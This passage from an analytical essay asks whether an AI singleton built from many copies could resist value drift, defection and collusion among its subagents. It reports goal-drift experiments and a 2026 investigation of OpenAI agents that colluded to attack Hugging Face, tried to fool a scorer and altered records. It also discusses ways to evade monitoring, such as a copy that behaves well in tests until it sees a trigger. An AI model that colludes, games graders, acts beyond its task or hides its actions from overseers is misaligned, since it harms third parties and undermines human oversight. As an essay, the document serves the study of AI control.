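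| Measure after 100 days | Random drift only | Random drift and shared pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between two copies | 2 | 2 |
| One copy's distance from the original | 1 | 5 |
| Distance of the average of 100 copies from the original | 0.01 | 4.01 |
| One copy's distance from the original, just before a ten-day reset | 0.1 | 0.14 |

The gap between two copies is the same in both columns, so comparing running copies can't reveal the pressure. Averaging the views of many copies removes the random part and leaves the shared part almost unchanged. Resets work in both cases, but if the pressure is strong enough to change a copy within a day or two, a reset every ten days comes too late, and the next copy will face the same pressure.

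The model also fails under selection, which can change a population even if no individual's goals change. Shulman's own plan for improving emulations, for example, is to train thousands or millions of copies with different methods, test them, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest.

Suppose the singleton tests 100 copies in each round and uses the best one as the template for the next. On average, the winner will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If scores have a correlation of 0.2 with wanting more resources for one's own department, the winner's desire for those resources will be about half a standard deviation above the mean. After ten rounds with the same spread, that desire will have risen by about five standard deviations in the template. Resets can't correct this, because they restore copies to the template, which has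 itself changed. The singleton would have to compare each new template with the first one and give up some performance to keep them alike.

Hanson expects much stronger selection on digital minds than on people today, because cheap copying could push their wages down to subsistence. A singleton could prevent this competition, but avoiding selection altogether would be harder, since promoting whatever works best is a form of selection.

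Other forces may limit drift. *Drift No More?* (2025) models how language models drift in long conversations. If *D* is the amount of drift, its average change from one turn to the next is *a* + *bD*, where *b* is negative. Large drift therefore tends to shrink, and drift settles around −*a*/*b* instead of wandering without limit. Reminding the models of their task lowered this level. The evidence includes a correlation stronger than −0.7 between the current drift and the next change. However, scores that fluctuated at random around a fixed level would also give a correlation of about −0.7, so there could still be a slow random walk beneath the noise.

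### Measured drift in AI agents

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave language-model agents a goal and then pressed them to abandon it. Each agent managed the portfolio of an imaginary investment firm and was told either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, it received news articles and emails favouring the other goal, but no direct instruction to change. The drift score, which runs from 0 (no drift) to 1, compares the share of its budget that the agent invested according to its goal under this pressure with the share it invested that way without pressure.

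The researchers tested four models with 20 random starting points. When they simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to reduce emissions. Stressing that the stated goal was the agent's only goal sharply reduced drift. In a harder test, agents had to pursue profits as a means to an end before returning to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profits, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned almost perfectly after 64. Agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy shares they should have avoided.

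Agents seem to drift partly because they imitate their own past behavior. Filling the history with one repeated word caused little drift, but replacing the agent's earlier replies with random strings caused much more, apparently because the agents continued the pattern. Arike and colleagues consider this evidence only suggestive. If this explanation is right, a copy that spends years on a temporary task may carry on with it out of something like habit, even if no argument has changed its mind.

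Newer models resist direct pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the profit-maximising version with eight models, and over 30 quarters only GPT-4o-mini drifted beyond small fluctuations. But when the researchers gave other models the transcript of a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted and asked them to continue its work for ten more quarters, many continued its drift. Some recognised the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently, and in a longer test with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did.

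In another experiment, the researchers changed the goal in an agent's basic instructions after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept following the old goal. A version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned at length before acting usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. These experiments suggest that rewriting a copy's instructions may not be enough to correct it if it keeps its history, though they used only ten runs per condition and newer models have since surpassed all those tested.

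Drift can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), Saebo, Gibson and colleagues gave coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row, under standing orders that favoured one value over another. In one case, the orders were to make a payment service faster by skipping a security check, while comments in the code argued for keeping it. GPT-5 mini's rate of disobedience rose to 100% by the ninth task. When the orders favoured security and the comments argued for speed, it drifted little. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely disobeyed in either case, although Haiku did drift towards privacy and security in other tests. The researchers suggest that such agents drift towards values they already hold strongly from training.

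Ordinary work can have a similar effect without anyone pressing for it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had an agent work on software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the three rounds, but only 54.4% afterwards, with its notes in view. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model itself had not changed, so deleting the notes would have restored its caution, but the agent would also have lost the strategies it had learned.

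*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) found much less drift in simulated conversations. The study gave 1,200 personas values from an international survey and had them hold about 4,000 discussions on topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. Only 2–7% of the personas drifted, but more than half had failed to express their assigned values from the start. At the end, the mix of values differed systematically from the assigned mix, with many moderate profiles collapsing into more traditional ones and some rare combinations becoming too common. Each persona took part in fewer than seven discussions on average, so the result can't show what would happen to copies that talked for years.

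These experiments mostly measure how well models follow written instructions, and none shows a model's deeper goals changing over long periods of use. They do suggest that much of the drift in present agents comes from the model's training and surroundings. The experiment with fifty agents also suggests this. When Alisch and colleagues ran their simulated world ten times from the same start, the agents accumulated different histories, but 32 of the 37 statistics describing each world as a whole remained stable across runs.

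### Supervising copies that need their memories

A singleton can't reset every subagent all the time if it wants them to learn. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes to give as little power as possible to copies that have acted and learned for a long time, and to surround them with others that have changed less. Its controls are these:

1. The institution resets copies to a tested state as often as their work allows.
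2. Several copies with slightly different backgrounds judge the same question, and a majority vote removes drift that is effectively random.
3. Copies with less exposure to the work supervise those with more.
4. Testers put each copy through simulated crises and temptations, and inspect its internal computations for signs that its goals have changed.

A research laboratory would combine long-running researchers with supervisors that have spent far less time on the same topic. The researchers may need to think about one topic for months, so the laboratory can't reset them every day. The supervisors would have to approve each new idea or design. They might not be able to tell whether every decision was the best one, but they could stop any that looked catastrophic.

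For important decisions, the institution could also start fresh copies of the original mind and ask them what its goals require. Because learning the necessary facts might influence them, it would give each copy a different summary, with the evidence in a different order. If their verdicts depended on the order, the institution would know that something other than the facts was affecting them. It could then choose an option that was not the best but would certainly not be catastrophic.

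*Cross-Context Review* (2026) offers some support for supervision by less-exposed copies. A language model reviewed work better in a fresh session, seeing only the finished product, than it did when reviewing repeatedly in the session that had produced the work. In the original session, reviewing twice had no clear benefit over reviewing once. The reviews also differed in language, which might explain part of the fresh session's advantage, and the experiment concerned errors in the work rather than drifting goals.

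The results of Menon and colleagues suggest that a fresh model supervising a drifted agent may adopt the drift if it reads the agent's whole history. The supervisor should therefore see the proposal first and as little of the history as possible. But limiting the history makes some problems harder to find. A plan to release the carbon-eating organism might look harmless, while the researcher's notes show that it stopped running cold-water tests after the first few became tedious.

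Forethought acknowledges that the testers may drift too, because they may have to read the same material that changed the copy they are testing. It argues that a few unaffected testers would be enough to report the problem, and the institution would then reset both the copy and its testers. This is less likely to work if the testers are copies of one mind, because an argument that persuades one of them will probably persuade the rest. Forethought suggests that a supervisor could instead watch for changes in parts of the other copy's computation without seeing the argument that caused them. This would avoid the problem if anyone could interpret those computations well enough.

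Testers also can't rehearse some situations. They can't easily simulate ten years of experience, and they can't produce the prime factors of a sufficiently large number, although a copy could recognise the factors if they appeared. A disloyal copy could wait for such a signal and behave well in every test until then.

The report nevertheless concludes that, more likely than not, an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. This seems reasonable for the case it considers, in which the minds are at about human level and the institution can take slow and expensive precautions. It is less convincing for a superintelligent singleton, whose less-exposed supervisors might not understand what they were approving.

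Another drawback of the controls, which the report mentions in a disclaimer, is that they suppress all changes in values, including those that come from careful reflection. An institution that feared drift enough could forbid philosophy, then new technology, and finally all change in society. It would keep its original goal without ever discovering that the goal was a mistake.

### Does drift produce useful critics?

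Drift in beliefs is often useful, since a copy that has spent years at sea will know things about cold water that copies on shore don't. The difficulty is keeping this knowledge while discarding any change in goals that came with it. If minds store knowledge and goals together, the singleton can't simply reset the goals and leave the knowledge intact.

Random drift in goals is a poor source of criticism because nothing directs it toward the singleton's mistakes. Suppose a copy could pick up any of 1,000 concerns, one of which is harvests, and each of 100 long-running copies picks up one at random. The chance that at least one of them comes to care about harvests is only about 10%. The other copies will object to plans for the sake of concerns that may deserve no attention, and the singleton cannot tell from its own goal which objections matter. Each of these copies may also have a motive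 to defect.

Shared pressure is no better at producing variety. In the payment-service test, all ten GPT-5 mini runs ended up disobeying, so a vote among them would have been unanimous. Even if the agents were right to insist on the security check, and values from their training corrected a bad order, they shared those values from the start, so the correction did not depend on their drifting apart. It did depend on comments that anyone with access to the code could have written, and under similar pressure Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from protecting people's privacy.

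Drift seems most likely to help when it comes from living with the consequences of the singleton's decisions. A copy that spends ten years among farmers may come to care about their harvests for good reasons, much as a diplomat may come to sympathise with the country where she is posted. Yet a loyalty test would treat this copy as faulty, because its goals no longer match the original's. The singleton could ask it for a full report before resetting it, and a fresh copy could learn from that report how many people the carbon dioxide plan would starve, but the report would give it no reason to care about them.

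## When does a subagent with different goals turn against the whole?

A copy that has come to care about harvests after ten years among farmers might argue against the carbon dioxide plan at every meeting, lose the vote, and then help carry the plan out. This copy disagrees with the plan, but it defects only if it knowingly works against the plan for the sake of the harvests, for example by falsifying a measurement or damaging the organism. Most people who disagree with their government or employer never do anything like this, so different goals can't fully explain defection.

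### A condition for defection

A subagent that is thinking of defecting has to consider what it would gain, what it would lose and how likely it is to get away with it. Let *p* be the chance that it succeeds, *G* its gain if it does, and *L* its loss if the singleton catches it. The subagent measures both by its own standards, compared with staying loyal. Defection pays on average when

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*.

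The gain should grow with the distance between the subagent's goals and the singleton's. Let *d* be that goal divergence, from 0 for identical goals to 1 for completely different ones, and suppose that the gain is 100*d* and the loss is 50. Defection then pays when

*d* > 0.5(1 − *p*)/*p*.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such quantities. The table shows how much divergence it takes to make defection worthwhile in this case and in a second case where the loss is only 5.

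| Chance of success | Loss of 50 | Loss of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Never pays | Pays above *d* = 0.2 |
| 0.5 | Pays above *d* = 0.5 | Pays above *d* = 0.05 |
| 0.8 | Pays above *d* = 0.125 | Pays above *d* = 0.0125 |

With a loss of 50 and a chance of success below one in three, even a subagent with completely different goals does better by staying loyal. If the chance rises to four in five, a mild difference in goals is enough to make it defect. The largest divergence that a singleton can contain, *d*<sub>unity</sub>, therefore depends on how well the singleton watches its rivals and what it can take away from them.

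Frequent resets make that second part harder. A copy that will lose its memories in ten days anyway would lose little from an early reset, so the loss may be closer to 5 than to 50. The resets that limit value drift could weaken the deterrent against whatever drift remains. A singleton might restore the deterrent by giving the copy something to lose, such as a continuing say in decisions about harvests.

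The condition is crude in other ways. A subagent that commands an army can do more for its private aims than one that runs a waterworks, even if both have the same *d*. An agent that refuses to deceive anyone will stay loyal even when the formula predicts defection. The formula also doesn't cover a loyal subagent that sabotages a plan because it believes the plan will end in disaster.

The chance of success also depends on how many others rebel. Suppose that one rebel has a 10% chance and a hundred rebels together have an 80% chance. A subagent with *d* = 0.2 needs a chance above 71% before it gains by defecting, so it will stay loyal while it is alone and join once it expects most of the others to join. The economist Timur Kuran gave a similar explanation of the revolutions of 1989. Many eastern Europeans had hidden their opposition until enough of their neighbours showed theirs, so almost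 nobody predicted the revolutions. A singleton could likewise watch its subagents behave well for centuries without learning what they would do once a revolt had begun.

### Can departments with the same values become enemies?

In an essay for Palladium, a magazine about governance, Wolf Tivy argues that a singleton would break up even if its parts agreed about ultimate values. Any large agency has to divide its work, and he thinks each division acquires its own politics. His examples include intelligence agencies, military branches, profit-driven industries and powerful cities, whose practical incentives he considers irreconcilable with one another.

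Uncertainty also creates divisions. A civilisation might not know whether to rely on heavy industry or on technology that works more like an ecosystem. Tivy doubts that anyone can settle this by reasoning alone, so somebody has to build both and compare them. Once both exist, they compete for space and resources, and each has supporters who depend on it.

A state that faces a strong enemy can make its factions cooperate, but a singleton has no outside enemy. Tivy argues that its factions would therefore compete constantly for power over one another and occasionally go to war. War would destroy any values that didn't help a faction win. Even a superintelligent dictator could not prevent this, because either the system would learn to evade him or he would have to take so much of the conflict into his own mind that he lost his coherence.

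This argument would change the condition for defection, because a department could gain from defecting even if *d* were zero. But a department that really shared the singleton's goal would have no obvious reason to want more than its share. Suppose the department of dams and the department of seeds both want only to end a famine. If the dam builders learn that seeds would save more lives, they have good reason to hand over their budget. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972) studies organisations whose members all have the same goal. Such members can still make poor decisions, because each knows only part of the situation, but none of them has anything to gain by misleading another.

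Human departments fight over budgets partly because their members also want promotion, job security and respect, so their goals differ even if they share an official mission. Members may also overrate their department's work because they see its benefits every day, which is a difference in belief. Artificial subagents need not have careers, but a singleton that rewards each department for its own results could give them similar incentives. If it also expands the departments that are best at getting resources, it will select for the desire to get them, whatever values the departments started with. Tivy's argument therefore works best as a warning about rewards and selection, and doesn't show that shared values are useless.

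His claim about outside threats is also too strong. Japan had no major civil war from 1638 until the 1860s, although some 260 lords governed their own domains with their own soldiers and no foreign power seriously threatened the country for most of that time. The Tokugawa shoguns made the lords spend regular periods in the capital and leave their families there as hostages, so the lords had more to lose if a revolt failed. The peace broke down after American warships arrived in 1853, so outside pressure helped divide the country rather than unite it.

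But the shoguns also restricted foreign travel and trade. This fits Tivy's separate argument that every political order rests on assumptions about the threats it will face, and that rapid development makes those assumptions obsolete. A singleton that kept inventing new technology could not rely on arrangements that had worked in a slowly changing society.

Tivy also draws on mathematical results by Gödel, Löb, Tarski and others that limit what a formal system can prove about itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years looking for agent designs that would provably keep their values and cooperate with their copies. Tivy takes their failure as a sign that stable rational agency may be impossible. But a singleton only needs its parts to cooperate reliably enough, which doesn't require a proof that they always will, and these theorems don't show how often agents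 without such a proof would stop cooperating.

### An institution that nobody could overthrow

By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can prevent internal threats to its supremacy. If two departments could fight a war that the centre couldn't stop, the world would no longer be a singleton. The definition doesn't show that a singleton could last, but Forethought describes how one might.

*AGI and Lock-in* describes a hypothetical "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic power and tries to keep it for as long as possible. The institution can produce any number of stably aligned agents, whose goals match its own and stay that way. These agents can do every job the institution depends on, from generating electricity to commanding troops, so nobody else can harm it by going on strike. Opponents would have to do something actively harmful, and the institution could assign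 a loyal agent to watch each of them.

This would be affordable if computing were cheap. Forethought estimates that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, and expects the price to fall a lot. The watchers wouldn't have to be perfect, because a serious attempt to bring down the institution would probably take many steps. If a plot needs ten steps and the watchers have an even chance of noticing each one, about one plot in a thousand will go unnoticed. With the numbers used above, defection would then never be worthwhile. Even if the watchers shared a blind spot that hid one plot in twenty from all of them, a plotter's chance of success would still be far below one in three.

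The institution might manage with less surveillance. Forethought suggests the institution mainly has to stop others from acquiring weapons powerful enough to threaten it and from leaving to found a rival power in space. Its subjects could have some influence, since an institution can prevent revolutions and still let people vote to change its policies.

Forethought also names two weaknesses that matter for a singleton made of subagents. A loyal agent may not understand what a much more capable one is doing, so the institution would have to stay at the forefront of AI, perhaps by banning any system better than its own. Centralising power may also expose the world to cyberattacks that a less centralised world would survive. Forethought calls cybersecurity its main uncertainty about whether an opponent could destroy the institution.

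The argument answers Tivy only if the institution can make agents that stay aligned, which he doubts. If its police and army are reliably loyal, quarrels among everybody else can't bring it down, but if they are departments with rival interests, they can join the quarrels they are supposed to stop.

Being so secure also has a drawback, because an institution that doesn't depend on its dissenters can safely ignore them. The copy that cares about harvests would have almost no chance of sabotaging the carbon dioxide plan, but it would have nothing to bargain with if the institution ignored its objections.

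### Chinese provinces and an American department store

For decades, China has combined strong central control with competition between its regions. The central leadership appoints and dismisses provincial leaders, while the provinces run much of the economy. The economist Chenggang Xu calls this a regionally decentralised authoritarian regime in *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development* (2011). Provinces and cities compete for growth and investment, and they have tried many reforms before the rest of the country adopted them. A governor who wants more for himself or his province can usually get it by doing well in this competition, and would risk his career by defying the centre.

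*Incentives, Information, and Organizational Form* (Maskin, Qian and Xu, 2000) explains part of the system's appeal. It compares an organisation divided by region, like China, with one divided by function, like the Soviet Union with its industrial ministries. The head of a steel ministry can blame poor results on problems that affect only steel. Two provinces with similar economies face similar problems, so the centre can learn more about each leader's performance by comparing their results. The paper presents Chinese data that support the assumptions behind this argument.

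It is less clear that the centre rewards economic success. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders were more likely to win promotion when their provinces grew faster. But in a 2012 study of the party's Central Committee, Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found that ties to senior leaders helped members rise, and found no evidence that growth did. If that is right, personal loyalty may have kept the provinces in line more than fair competition did. China's growth also had many other causes, including market reforms, foreign trade and a very low starting point, so it doesn't show how much the competition contributed.

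Olivier Blanchard and Andrei Shleifer argued in 2001 that local governments helped new businesses in China but often obstructed them in Russia, because only the Chinese centre was strong enough to reward and punish local leaders. The two countries differ in so many ways that the comparison is suggestive at best, but it is consistent with the condition for defection, in which the loss from being caught matters as much as the difference in goals.

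Competing provinces did defect in smaller ways. Some protected local firms by keeping out goods from other provinces. In 2017, the governor of Liaoning admitted that officials there had falsified fiscal figures for several years. Such falsification is a serious problem for a singleton that wants rivals to help it find the truth, because rivals who depend on a good report have a reason to corrupt the evidence. The provinces also compete only over how to achieve the centre's goals, and they cannot openly challenge the party's right to set them.

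Sears, once the largest retailer in the United States, had a much worse experience with internal competition. In 2008, its chairman, Eddie Lampert, divided the company into more than 30 units, each with its own president and its own profit-and-loss accounts. He hoped the results would show which parts of the business deserved more money. According to a 2013 *Bloomberg Businessweek* article by Mina Kimes, who interviewed former executives, the appliance unit had to pay the unit that owned Kenmore, Sears's own brand, so it displayed other makers' products more prominently. The article also reported that the clothing unit cut its staff, expecting sales assistants from other units to help its customers.

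The managers didn't need different ultimate goals to behave like this. They presumably all wanted Sears to survive, but the company judged each by their own unit's profits. The case supports the incentive part of Tivy's argument. It doesn't show how agents who cared only about the whole company would behave, since few managers are indifferent to their own pay and position.

Sears filed for bankruptcy in 2018, but not all of its decline can be blamed on the reorganisation. Sales were already falling before 2008, the financial crisis came almost immediately after the reorganisation, and Walmart and online shops were taking customers. Lampert also spent little on improving the stores. Former executives may have had their own reasons to criticise him. Nobody can observe how an undivided Sears would have done.

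Each Chinese province has its own factories, roads and workers, so it can often do better without making another province do worse. The units of Sears shared the same shops, customers and advertising, which made it easy for one unit to profit at another's expense. It could therefore be safer for a singleton to let forty societies compete than forty departments that all work on one release of the carbon-eating organism. But rivals who review that release have to work on the same plan, which makes them more like the units of Sears.

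### Why near-identical subagents may defect together

More divergence gives each subagent a stronger motive to defect, but a revolt usually takes several subagents, and they have to agree on what to do afterwards. Suppose ten subagents with *d* = 0.6 could overthrow the singleton only by acting together, and each would lose 50 if they failed. If they all want the same thing, success is worth 60 to each of them, and joining is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 45%. If each wants something different and they divide the world equally, success is worth only about 6 to each, and the chance of success has to be above 89%. They might improve on an equal division by bargaining, but they would first have to trust one another not to reveal the plot.

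Subagents with different goals are also more likely to expose the plot. Suppose ten of them hear about it and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the plot will stay secret about 11% of the time. Ten identical copies with the same information would all make the same decision, so the plot would stay secret 80% of the time. An informer with no loyalty to the singleton may still prefer it to the world the plotters want.

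The same arithmetic applies to loyalty. Suppose ten subagents guard the singleton's most important machinery, each has a 1% chance of being disloyal, and a takeover needs at least six of them.

| | Independent subagents | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is disloyal | 9.6% | 1% |
| At least six are disloyal | About 1 in 5 billion | 1% |

A varied group of subagents is more likely than a group of identical copies to include a disloyal one, but much less likely to fall under the control of disloyal ones. Identical copies are therefore safer if one disloyal subagent could do irreparable damage alone, but far more dangerous if it would take several, because whatever turns one copy against the singleton will probably turn them all. Subagents can share disloyalty just as they can share a blind spot, so their unity doesn't guarantee their loyalty to the singleton.

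### The OpenAI agents that acted together

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, most of them running on the same model, broke their instructions together. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills and had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

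OpenAI allowed an investigation by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

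Each agent had to break into a particular program through one specified weakness. The designers of the test estimate that this was impossible for 30–40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and soon found a general one. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. The investigators used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and it classified 97 as interested in the scorer.

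Participation spread quickly. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. Many knew they were doing something wrong. They noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

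Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another continued with the attack but avoided deleting or restarting the company's machines. A third had made discoveries on which the attack depended, but vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to private data because it considered this manipulative. The investigators did not count refusals, so the exact number is unknown. About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but not all of them had refused. Many were probably absent, since most agents using the board at the time took part.

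A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting people to what the others were doing, but none did. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to contact anyone and didn't look for one. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had even a 1% chance of warning someone, about 12 would have done so, and the chance of complete silence would have been about 1 in 170,000. So either the agents' decisions were not independent, or the chance that any one agent would speak up was extremely small.

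Agents defected partly because those certain to fail by following the rules had little to lose by breaking them, so even a small chance of success could make cheating worthwhile. For the group's riskiest experiments, in which an agent could ruin its own run to gather information for the rest, recruiters similarly looked for agents that had little computing budget left or believed the scorer would reject them anyway. They told one hesitant agent that it had nothing to lose and that its sacrifice would save hundreds.

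But the formula doesn't explain why so many agents helped others at their own expense. Agents shared discoveries that were of no use for their own tasks, and some wrote of helping their peers or "the collective". Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that used the others' work without contributing. Few agents seemed to consider that people might catch them. They reasoned a great deal about deceiving the scorer but rarely about hiding anything from people. About 7% did alter records of their own actions, mostly in small and obvious tests.

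The agents cooperated well, given that nobody had organised them. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others developed rules for pausing or vetoing risky actions. But they also ignored some of those rules, overwrote one another's work and sometimes mistook one agent for another. These failures still lend some support to Hanson's doubt that shared values guarantee good coordination. The agents also had a common opponent in the scorer, and Tivy expects factions to unite when they have one. The incident can't show how long they would have stayed united after defeating the scorer.

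The agents' similarity may not have been the main cause. Many had impossible tasks, they read the same messages, and each new participant made the attack look more normal to the next. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could have led them to treat other agents' messages as instructions. There was no comparison group of agents from several companies with different training. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so adding a second model didn't prevent the attack. But both models came from OpenAI, and the investigators didn't report whether one was more willing to join than the other.

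The evidence has other limits. OpenAI set the dates, and the investigation covered only seven questions the two sides had agreed on. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say every important removal was disclosed. They could not run new tests on the internal model. The 1,200 agents were also a small and unusual subset of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, because they had found the message board, often while looking for ways to cheat.

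Even so, the incident is strong evidence against the assumption that agents with similar minds will keep one another honest. The agents were closely united with one another, but not with the people who had given them their tasks. A singleton that filled its offices with copies of one mind could face the same problem if some pressure turned that mind against its orders. A few subagents that didn't share the others' interests might have refused to join or warned someone, though they would also have needed a safe way to do so.

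Wijk and colleagues, investigating the attack, had far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in it. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that it was lying to protect the other agents, but they admitted that they might not have noticed if it had been.

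## Would the rivals merge or collude until no rivalry is left?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together against their instructions. Rivals inside a singleton could also stop opposing one another without disobeying anyone, because each gains more by making a deal than by arguing. The singleton would stay unified but lose the disagreement that helped it find mistakes.

Merging means that subagents with different goals or beliefs agree to act from then on as one agent with a joint policy. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AIs that want to cooperate with companies that do. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but a merged company has more trouble with managers and employees who pursue their own ends. For AIs,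 merging would mean something like creating a third AI to act for both, and Dai thought this might be much more attractive for them than for companies.

People discussing the idea online later suggested a way for two AIs to merge without trusting each other. The AIs would negotiate a design for a new AI, build it in a place that both could watch, gradually hand over their resources to it, and then shut down. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai added that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it probably couldn't merge with one that doesn't. Subagents that all accept correction from the same singleton in the same way would not face this obstacle.

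### Committees that gain by giving up vetoes

Rivals have little reason to merge if they lose nothing by staying separate. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a committee of two that changes its pizza order only if both members agree. One wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever it already has. It isn't indifferent between them, because an indifferent buyer would accept a free swap.

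Such preferences are incomplete, so no single scale of scores (a utility function) can represent them. But nobody can exploit the committee by leading it through a circle of trades, because it never accepts a trade that makes any member worse off. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any non-circular preferences over a finite number of options. His main real-world example was a financial market, where every trader can refuse a trade. On this view, a singleton whose rivals all held vetoes could stay divided indefinitely without wasting anything.

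Four years later, Wentworth had changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) use their own pizza tastes as an example. Wentworth likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. Lorell likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They receive a series of offers to swap their current pizza, and either can veto a swap. Wentworth will veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell will veto one from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

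Suppose that 20 times in 100, they end up with mushroom because Wentworth vetoed a final offer of anchovy, and that 40 times in 100, they end up with anchovy because Lorell vetoed a final offer of pepperoni. Before the offers begin, they could sign a contract under which Wentworth always gives up his veto and Lorell gives up his only if a coin lands heads.

| Final pizza | With vetoes | With the contract |
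|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 20 | 0 |
| Anchovy | 40 | 40 |
| Pepperoni | 40 | 60 |

The contract leaves the amount of anchovy unchanged and turns 20 mushroom pizzas into pepperoni, which both prefer. It also gives the committee a single ranking to act on. If the coin lands heads, that ranking is pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom. If it lands tails, pepperoni and anchovy tie for first.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that subagents can make a contract like this whenever their committee prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. Once no such cases remain, the committee behaves as if it had one utility function. They conclude that subagents have an incentive to keep making contracts until they become a single agent.

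They also list weaknesses in the argument. The members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they accept or refuse a pizza. If they looked ahead then too, they would have to value each pizza partly for what they might later trade it for, and that value would change with time and new information. The members also have to expect the same offers, or they may find no odds that suit them both.

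The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that a committee can make the same gains without completing its preferences. If it has a mushroom pizza and foresees an offer of anchovy followed by one of pepperoni, it can accept both, because the final result is better for everyone. If it can't foresee the second offer, it won't know it missed anything, so it has no reason to change. Wentworth and Lorell allow that a designer or a training process might instead choose the committee's preferences in advance. But then the pressure to merge would come from whoever trains the committee, and a singleton that wanted to keep its rivals could train them differently.

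Bargaining can also fail. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller keep their valuations secret, no voluntary arrangement can in general guarantee every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy. Each has a reason to misstate what the deal is worth to them. Subagents with different goals would also have a reason to misstate their valuations, unless they could inspect one another's minds.

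If the contracts do work, they could weaken checking long before the rivals become one agent. Suppose one reviewer cares about harvests, another cares about the climate, and both hold vetoes. The harvest reviewer might agree not to block a risky release of the carbon-eating organism if the climate reviewer agrees not to block the clearing of a forest for farmland. Legislators often make such trades, which are called logrolling. Both reviewers get more of what they want, but nobody stops either project, and the inhabitants who relied on the vetoes had no part in the deal.

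A reviewer that differed from the singleton only in its beliefs would be harder to bribe, because it would have no private aim that a favour could satisfy. It might still give up its veto on a plan it considers slightly harmful in return for influence over one it considers much worse.

### Parties that make different predictions

Subagents that disagree about the facts can also reach a deal by betting. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) studied an agent that acts for two parties with different goals and beliefs. They asked which policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party, by that party's own estimate, without being worse for the other.

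In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20, the whole cake at 30 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Splitting the cake in half gives each of them 20. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both therefore want the robot to decide by colour, even though neither cares what colour the cake is.

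A robot that gave Alice's and Bob's interests fixed weights could not follow this policy. Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal agent must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the agent then observed, so the party that predicted better gains influence.

Suppose two subagents merge with equal weights. One gives an event a probability of 0.9, the other gives it 0.3, and the event happens. Multiplying gives

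0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

The two products are divided by their sum, 0.60, so that they add up to 1, which gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. After a second event to which each predictor gave the same probability as it gave the first, the products are 0.675 and 0.075, and the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. After ten such events, the better predictor's weight is 59,049 times the other's.

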